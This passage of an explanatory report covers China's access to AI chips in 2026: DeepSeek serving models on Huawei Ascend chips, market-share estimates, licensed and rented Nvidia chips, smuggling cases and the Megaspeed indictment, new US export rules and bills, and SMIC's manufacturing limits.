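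Baidu reported using 47 percent of its H800s' computing power when training ERNIE 4.5, or about 465 trillion operations per second per chip. That is 1.7 times what the Shenzhen team achieved after tuning. Some of the gap may come from V4's method of selecting which earlier text to consult, which is hard to run efficiently. The Shenzhen team was also adding to a finished model's training, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch.

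By July 2026, Chinese chips made up more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

### Serving users on Ascend chips

DeepSeek has moved faster in serving users. It worked closely with Huawei to make V4 run on Ascend chips, and Huawei promised "full support" for the model (Fortune, 2026). In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run a later model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

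DeepSeek also published figures from its live service on Ascend 950DTs, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and then received 137.9 tokens per second. Their prompts averaged 98,440 tokens, about the length of a novel.

The wait was short because the chips had little new text to process. On average, the system had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of each prompt, such as the earlier part of a conversation, which left about 2,760 new tokens. At the published speed of 26,030 new tokens per second, one chip could process these in about a tenth of a second. A completely new prompt of the same length would take almost four seconds.

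Still, these figures come from real users' requests, and 138 tokens per second is much faster than anyone can read. DeepSeek estimated that each chip earned about 118 yuan ($16) per hour at off-peak prices. It described the traffic as large-scale, which does not show how much of its service still ran on Nvidia GPUs.

The larger model, V4-Pro, was harder to serve. After V4's release, DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end hardware limited the V4-Pro service, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. Easing the shortage depended on Huawei delivering more Ascend systems in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek also had difficulty programming the chips for this model.

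### Moving code off CUDA

Changing the PyTorch code is often the easiest part of moving a model from Nvidia to Ascend. The developer replaces references to CUDA with Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and PyTorch then calls Huawei's kernels. Many ordinary calculations work at this point.

When CANN has no kernel for an operation the model needs, or only a slow one, an engineer has to write one for a chip that works differently from an Nvidia GPU. A CUDA programmer describes what thousands of parallel threads should do, while an Ascend programmer divides the data into blocks, moves them into the chip's small local memories and schedules separate units for matrix arithmetic and everything else. If the blocks are the wrong size, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

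*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the extra work this can create for a small user. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set out to run two versions of V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips, one to grade other models' answers and one to answer questions about images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Yu also had to leave off some features that speed up the work because they gave wrong results or caused crashes.

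When Yu split the image model between two groups of chips, the software merged several streams of data that should have stayed separate. The fault was especially hard to notice because the program kept running, although its output was corrupted. Finding such an error requires comparing the model's calculations layer by layer with those of a version known to be correct, often the original running on an Nvidia GPU.

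The chips also failed intermittently under load, so Yu added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The grading service worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

Both models eventually worked correctly, and Yu concluded that the main burden was engineering effort rather than the price of the hardware. Yu tested demanding models on a single server without a controlled comparison with Nvidia, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong with Ascend than of how much slower it generally is.

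Shan and Patel give a much more favourable account, calling Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expecting DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, perhaps 2027. They wrote in October 2026, after DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of six of its programming tools. One was TileLang, a language that lets engineers write kernels at a higher level and leave much of the chip-specific detail to a compiler. DeepSeek had already used TileLang for most of V4's special kernels, which made them easier to move to another type of chip.

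The two accounts are compatible, because DeepSeek has specialists who write their own kernels and Yu relied mostly on public software. This work also costs nearly the same however many chips a developer has. If ten engineers cost 10 million yuan a year, they add 1,000 yuan per chip for a company with 10,000 chips and 625,000 yuan for a laboratory with 16. As large companies publish their tools, smaller users can avoid part of the expense, but they still have to test their own models.

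Some Chinese chipmakers try to make switching from Nvidia easier by keeping their programming models similar to Nvidia's. Moore Threads and MetaX designed their software so that developers can convert much of their CUDA code automatically. Hygon based its software on AMD's, which has similar conversion tools. These tools help with ordinary code, but engineers still have to retune kernels that they tuned for a particular Nvidia GPU.

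### Market shares

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 55 percent in 2025. The share was 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

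| Research firm and period | Foreign chips | Chinese chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce, 2024 | 63% | 37% |
| TrendForce, 2025 | 34% | 66% |
| TrendForce, 2026 (forecast) | 21% | 79% |
| IDC, 2025 | 59% | 41% |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | At least 34% (Nvidia alone) | At least 47% (five makers) |

IDC and TrendForce disagree widely about 2025, though they agree on the direction of change. IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards, while TrendForce measured the AI server market, and they may have treated smaller chips or unofficial imports differently. The 2025 figure was lower than the 42 percent that TrendForce had forecast in May 2025.

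Huawei had 28 percent of the market in the first half of 2026. The next largest Chinese makers were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7 percent, Cambricon with 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3. Huawei's shipments rose to 572,000 from just over 300,000 a year earlier, but IDC's annual figures imply that they had already reached about half a million in the second half of 2025. Nvidia's shipments fell from roughly a million in that half to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, so its decline explains more of the latest change than Huawei's growth does.

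American controls only partly explain that retreat. The Associated Press reports that Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead by the time the US government agreed to H200 sales. In August 2026 TrendForce still considered H200 deliveries "highly uncertain" and expected Chinese chips to take almost 90 percent of China's high-end market that year (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). DIGITIMES expected Chinese makers to ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips for data centres in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025 but only about 13 percent of the world total.

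Chip counts are also a poor measure of computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether they included the B200 and B300. Compared with 572,000 Ascend 910Cs, Nvidia's 678,000 chips would have had about a fifth of the computing power if all were H20s, and almost one and a half times the computing power if all were H200s.

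## How many American AI chips still reach Chinese companies?

Few advanced American AI chips seem to have reached China through licensed sales between April 2025 and May 2026, although the US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000. Chinese companies probably got more computing power by renting chips in other countries. One contract planned for Malaysia covered about 36,000 Nvidia B200s. Smugglers may have brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but that estimate is very uncertain.

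### The H20 and the 15 percent payment

Nvidia sold H20s to China in large numbers until April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for them. In the quarter that ended that month, the company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the requirement took effect. Press reports put the price at $12,000 to $15,000 each, which implies between 300,000 and 400,000 chips in about ten weeks. Nvidia couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

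The government changed its policy three months later. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips, the H20 and AMD's MI308.

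The payment had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application. That month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive the 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it.

By then the Chinese government had become the bigger obstacle. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors. Within weeks Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China between May and July. In the next quarter, it sold about $50 million worth of H20s, or roughly 4,000 chips.

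AMD did better, selling $390 million of its MI308 AI chips to China in the fourth quarter of 2025. This is the clearest example of licensed sales that went through. If an MI308 cost about as much as an H20, AMD delivered around 30,000 of them.

### The H200 and the 25 percent payment

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a chip with almost seven times the H20's computing power. He also raised the government's share to 25 percent, and this time officials seem to have found a legal way to collect it.

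Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff on imported chips whose computing power and memory bandwidth fall within either of two narrow ranges, one covering the H200 and the other AMD's MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies are exempt, so in practice the tariff applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. The duty on an H200 declared at $30,000 would be $7,500.

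Exporters may be able to avoid the tariff. The tariff order rules out the usual refund of duty on re-exported goods, but Pillsbury points out that a separate customs procedure lets companies import goods duty-free for testing if they re-export them within a set period. BIS gives testing as its reason for bringing China-bound H200s to the United States.

### Approved, not shipped

Export licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's records on AI chips for China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had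 approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent.

The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. That list is separate from the Entity List and doesn't by itself prevent a company from receiving chips. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in some of its sales.

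These approvals cover a lot of computing power compared with what Chinese companies can make. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have nearly twice the computing power of the 572,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, assuming those were Ascend 910Cs.

But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS labelled the entries "Approved, not shipped". J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated local news report, dates the BIS summary to 11 May 2026 and says it covers 21 applications. In February, Nvidia told investors it had earned nothing from H200s for China and didn't know whether the Chinese government would let them in.

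China had therefore probably received almost no licensed H200-class chips by mid-May 2026. Nobody has published delivery figures for the months since, so the total by December could have been anywhere from zero to several hundred thousand.

IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026 is hard to reconcile with such low deliveries. If almost none of them were licensed H200s, most must have been weaker products that need no licence, such as the L20, or chips from older stock or unofficial imports.

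### Why China discouraged purchases

In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring H200s into the country. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Chinese officials have cited security as a reason for caution. When the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025, it correctly pointed out that members of the US Congress wanted exported AI chips to carry tracking functions. But their proposal is not evidence that the H20 already had such functions.

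The other likely reason is to protect sales of Chinese chips. Companies that can buy H200s have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips, so Huawei gets fewer orders and has less money to design its next chip.

The approvals in January fit this second reason better. If officials had believed that H200s contained backdoors, they probably wouldn't have let three of the country's most important technology companies have them. A government that wanted to help its best AI developers train models while keeping most orders for domestic chipmakers would ration imports in roughly this way. Lutnick's comments about keeping China dependent probably also made Chinese leaders less willing to allow imports, since the Financial Times reported that they found the comments insulting.

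### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer can use American chips without importing them. Its engineers log in to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, upload their data and training program, and download the finished model. The chips belong to a company based outside China, so the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies doesn't apply when that company buys them. BIS's 2009 opinion left renting the chips unrestricted, and BIS confirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

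Renting gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could legally import. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips, in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani.

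A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so ByteDance's contract alone would provide roughly 1.3 billion TPP, equivalent to about 82,000 H200s. The total for all Chinese companies could be several times higher, but most rental contracts are private. The two reported contracts are also plans, and a customer may use less capacity than it reserved.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS began to restrict this route on 19 November 2026. It said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual because BIS normally writes export rules itself.

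Suppliers now need a licence for AI chips that they know will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from China, Macau and the other countries in group D:5. That limit is equivalent to 758 H200s or about 333 B200s, and ByteDance's planned contract in Malaysia would be more than 100 times the limit.

A company limited to 758 H200s would need just over a year to train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the same efficiency as in the earlier example with 10,000 chips. That is too slow to keep up with rivals, but that many chips are enough to train much smaller models, adapt an existing one or serve a large number of users.

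Linked sites count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a big contract among several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys 2,000 H200s for Australian customers, loses those customers and then offers the chips to a Chinese developer, it may need a licence even though the original purchase didn't require one. Foreign server makers also can't rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

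BIS extended the licence requirement for AI chips to cover all sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there. Customers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

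The Japanese subsidiary in the first section's example could still rent H200s under this rule, as long as the data centre stayed within the limit for all its Chinese customers combined.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes a possible exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show someone. To use the exemption, operators must investigate the customer and report to BIS. ByteDance might qualify for the computers that choose videos for TikTok, but presumably not for those that train its chatbots.

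Data centres that already exceeded the limit on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. Those that keep serving Chinese customers without a licence may "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this penalty because the chips are already abroad and the agency hasn't fully withdrawn its view that renting them out isn't an export. The penalty would matter less to an operator that never needs another American chip, but few large data centres are in that position.

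### Objections to the rule

Data-centre companies can fairly complain that BIS has changed its position. They built sites and signed contracts relying on written opinions that renting out computing power was legal. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were lawful. If BIS acted on those assertions, it could penalise companies for something they had good reason to think was allowed.

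Most large cloud companies link their data centres, so an operator with small Chinese customers in six countries might exceed the limit without serving any big Chinese developer. The operator must also know who ultimately owns each customer, which is hard when the customer is a reseller.

BIS replies that restricting chip shipments achieves little if the same company can rent the chips across the border. This argument is strong, because before November a Chinese company that BIS would have refused 1,000 B200s could rent 36,000 abroad without asking BIS for permission, and the military or intelligence uses that BIS worries about don't depend on where the chips are.

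The commercial objection is harder to settle. Nvidia argued that the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 would weaken American competitiveness. Slow licensing could have the same effect in Malaysia or Brazil. In December 2026 buyers there had few alternatives, because Chinese makers expected to supply only about 13 percent of the world's high-end AI chips that year and had plenty of demand at home. The risk will grow if Chinese makers produce more chips.

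The rule may still change. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Trump has suggested a much stricter policy. On 20 November he said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", and promised "tremendous penalties", according to EconoTimes. He gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his own officials. Taken literally, such a policy would stop far more than sales to data centres with Chinese customers, so his statement is a poor guide to what BIS will do.

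### How many chips are smuggled?

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Because smuggling is secret, any such figure has to be extrapolated from cases that journalists and investigators happen to find.

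Counting smuggled chips understates their importance, because smugglers have little reason to bring in weak chips that companies can buy legally. If all 140,000 had been H100s, they would have matched the computing power of about 940,000 H20s.

The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion in restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025. At $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, that is between 17,000 and 25,000 chips, or up to 100,000 a year at that rate. The figure is a minimum from an unusual period, but it is compatible with the think tank's estimate.

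Criminal cases provide another rough check.

| Place and date | Goods, according to the authorities | Status when announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million, possibly containing Nvidia chips | Three men charged with fraud |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | A company and its owner had pleaded guilty |
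| New York, December 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | Three men charged |

The New York case is by far the largest. If a server with eight AI chips costs about $300,000, then $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, with a total of about 67,000 chips. Prosecutors haven't proved the case, and some of those servers may never have reached China. Even so, a single alleged scheme this large makes the low end of the think tank's range, 10,000 chips in a year, hard to believe.

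A reasonable estimate for 2024 and 2025 is around 100,000 chips a year, though the true number could be a few tens of thousands or several hundred thousand. There is too little evidence to say whether smuggling rose or fell in 2026. Licensed H200s would have reduced the incentive to smuggle if Chinese companies had received them.

The Justice Department announced the Texas case on 8 December 2025. Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales, although prosecutors were describing the chip as a threat in China's hands. The two decisions are compatible, since a licensed sale lets the government check the buyer and collect its 25 percent.

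### The Megaspeed case

The New York case also involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The rentals were legal at the time. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors want to know whether Megaspeed was also involved in sending chips on to China, and that the company denies wrongdoing.

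On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced an indictment that replaced an earlier one and added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shao used companies he owned to hide orders for Megaspeed and customers in China. The charges against him involve more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

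The other defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, formerly worked for the American server maker Super Micro. All three face charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The indictment does not charge any company.

Prosecutors also say that one of Shao's companies makes parts for Chinese missiles and radar, and that some of the servers went to customers with ties to the Chinese military. If they prove this, the case will be stronger evidence of a military danger than most smuggling cases, in which the final users were unknown or commercial. But a company that makes missile parts doesn't necessarily use AI chips to design them.

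The investigation took more than two years to reach this point. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over. Democrats on two House committees have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry. In its public account of the case, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

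### Jensen Huang's testimony

The case became a political problem for Nvidia when it emerged that Jensen Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that he denied sharing sensitive information and was due to testify again behind closed doors on 10 December.

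*3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reported that Huang now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

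Huang's change of mind matters because Nvidia had argued against stricter rules by claiming there was no smuggling. It adds little to the estimates of how many chips are smuggled, because Nvidia knows which companies it sells to, but its servers often pass through several other firms before anyone uses them.

### The bills before Congress

The hearing helped three export-control bills that had been before Congress for months. As of 9 December 2026, none had become law, but all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). House leaders had released the text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it.

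| Bill | Main effect |
| --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress power over advanced chip exports |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track their chips |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The Blackwell ban would change little at first. The B200 exceeds the limits that BIS set in January 2026, so an application to export it to China already faces a presumption of denial. But BIS can relax its own policy, as it did for the H200, and a law would prevent that for 18 months. According to Pillsbury, the version of the AI Overwatch Act that a House committee passed in January would also have required the government to notify Congress 30 days before approving any licence to export AI chips to China. A similar provision in the final text could slow H200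 sales too.

Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Reuters that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This could go further than the November rule, which mainly requires a licence to supply or transfer chips, because it would apply directly to chips already in a foreign data centre.

The Chip Security Act might make large shipments harder to hide, but it would also strengthen China's security argument against buying American chips. In 2025, a Chinese regulator already suspected the H20 of reporting its location, and the Act would require sellers to track their chips.

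McGuire said the MATCH Act's supporters had accepted a weaker version, but it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China had objected to all three bills in July.

The bills had good prospects in December. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved their inclusion in the annual defence bill shortly before he led the hearing with Huang. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, and notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But a measure included in an early version can still be removed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got the similar Gain AI Act cut from that year's defence bill.

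## What stops a Chinese firm from making its own advanced processor?

A Chinese company can design advanced AI chips, but in 2026 it would have trouble getting enough of them made. American rules keep most such designs out of TSMC's factories. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has a process good enough for many AI chips but too little capacity to meet demand. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also scarce.

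Suppose a Shanghai start-up that is not on the Entity List wants to sell an AI chip. Its processor die will measure 600 square millimetres, a little under three quarters of the size of the Nvidia A100's die, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The start-up would have to deal with foreign suppliers at every stage.

| What it needs | Main foreign suppliers | Main restriction | Chinese substitute |
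| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Licence for tools for the newest transistor type | Empyrean and others, with gaps for large digital chips |
| Licensed circuits | Arm, Synopsys | Arm withholds its most powerful server cores | RISC-V and in-house designs |
| A foundry | TSMC, Samsung | BIS presumes that advanced chips are controlled AI chips | SMIC |
| Chipmaking machines (for the foundry) | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Licences for advanced factories | Good in some steps, weak in lithography |
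| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Licence since December 2024 | CXMT, at an early stage |

### Designing the chip

A Chinese start-up would probably use American design software. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reported that Chinese companies designed most of their AI chips with tools from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Siemens is German, but its chip-design business is based in the United States. In April 2025 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that the three companies held more than 70 percent of the Chinese market.

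Since August 2022 BIS has required a licence to send China software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In the FinFET transistors of most current advanced chips, the gate touches the channel on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor it surrounds the channel, so less current leaks when the switch is off. TSMC uses these transistors in its 2-nanometre process. SMIC's best process uses FinFETs, so the 2022 control does not hinder the design of chips that SMIC will make.

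In late May 2025 the Commerce Department went much further and told the three suppliers by letter that they needed licences to sell design software to China. Synopsys told its Chinese staff to stop sales and services. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to allow more rare earth exports.

The six-week ban was too short to test how Chinese designers would manage without American tools. Customers usually pay for the software for a few years at a time and unlock it with a key, so most could keep working. A longer ban would have hurt more as the keys expired. BIS had clarified in December 2024 that its controls cover software keys, so a customer who may not receive a program may not receive a new key for it.

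Chinese software could replace only part of what the start-up uses. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, is strongest in tools for analogue circuits and display panels, and its toolset for large digital processors was still incomplete in 2025. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, but those tools are two generations behind what the start-up's chip needs.

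Controls on individual customers have also failed to stop some sales. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2. The sales took place after BIS had put the university on the Entity List.

Licensed circuit designs are a smaller problem. An AI chip needs only a few modest CPU cores to manage its arithmetic units, and RISC-V cores are good enough. Even Huawei could still use Arm's technology. Patel and colleagues found Arm's small A510 cores, designed in Britain and France, in Huawei's 2023 phone chip.

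The circuits that connect the processor to its memory and to other chips are harder to replace. They handle very fast electrical signals, and engineers have to tune them for a specific foundry's process. If the start-up designs its chip for TSMC and then has to move to SMIC, it must license or develop these circuits again and redo much of the layout.

### Why TSMC may refuse the order

Once the design has passed its tests on FPGAs, the start-up needs a foundry. TSMC would be the obvious choice, but it can't accept a customer's word that a chip is too weak to need a licence. BIS ended that practice in January 2025, after AI dies that TSMC had made for another customer reached Huawei.

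BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the test. It applies to logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export one, BIS presumes that it is an AI chip for data centres and falls under 3A090.a. The exporter could originally overcome that presumption in three ways:

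1. BIS has approved or authorised the designer, and the designer states that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the thresholds.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and attests to the same limit.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

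A transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, but the foundry can check it without trusting the customer. The limit is also sensibly placed between Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which has 21 billion transistors and is below the AI chip thresholds, and the A100, which has 54 billion and is just above them.

The quickest way to estimate a die's transistor count is to multiply its area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so the start-up's die has about 55 billion. A die of 300 square millimetres would have 27 billion, which is under the limit. Dies in the same package count together, so the start-up couldn't get under the limit by putting two small dies side by side. It could only sell them as separate chips and leave the customer to connect them.

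The designer route was never much use to Chinese companies, because authorised designers must come from Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and can't have a Chinese parent company. Chinese companies still had the two routes based on transistor counts, which were enough for many phone and car chips.

In November 2026 BIS closed those two routes to Chinese designers. According to the Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change covers any designer located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is there. It also covers designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up firms in Southeast Asia, splitting AI chips into pieces below the limit and ordering them from Taiwanese or Korean foundries.

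The November rule seems to affect far more than disguised AI chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors. The January 2025 rule let TSMC ship such a chip after a transistor count, but the November rule apparently requires TSMC to treat it as a data-centre AI chip unless BIS approves Xiaomi as a designer. BIS says this gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use foundries in third countries, so the breadth may be deliberate.

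Small designers with no Chinese connection also lose out. 이 reports that they were the main users of the transistor routes because they lacked approved status. BIS (2026) was more lenient with designers in allied countries, giving them until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. Those who apply after that date keep temporary authorisation for 180 days.

The Shanghai start-up could ask BIS to approve it, or TSMC could apply for a licence, but neither is likely to work. The case-by-case review of January 2026 is for chips already on sale in the United States, so a new Chinese AI chip still faces a presumption of denial. The start-up could avoid this presumption by ordering a 28-nanometre chip with older, flat transistors, but it would get only about a sixth as many transistors in the same area.

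### Making the chip at SMIC

That leaves SMIC, which has to work without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography machines use a mask to project a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print very fine lines in one pass. ASML of the Netherlands makes all the EUV machines on the market and has never had permission to ship one to China.

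SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. One exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. To make finer patterns, a foundry can print them in stages, a technique called multi-patterning:

1. The machine prints a set of lines 80 nanometres apart, and the foundry etches them into the wafer.
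2. The foundry coats the wafer again and returns it to the machine.
3. The machine prints a second set of lines halfway between the first, and the foundry etches those.
4. The lines are now 40 nanometres apart, provided that the second set was in exactly the right place. If it was a few nanometres off, neighbouring wires may touch or a connection may miss.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured wires 32.5 nanometres apart in a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone chip made with SMIC's latest process, N+3. That is too close for two exposures, so SMIC must use a more elaborate form of multi-patterning for its finest layers.

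The wires in SMIC's N+3 process are closer together than those in Intel's new 18A process, which are 36 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison true but cherry-picked, because wire spacing is only one part of a process. N+3 fits 38 percent fewer transistors into the same area than 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. It is about as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that entered production in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

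N+3 matches N6 on density, but Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, judges that it falls short of modern processes in both speed and efficiency. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also finds a significant gap in efficiency. The start-up's chip would therefore do less work per watt, and its customers would need more electricity and cooling.

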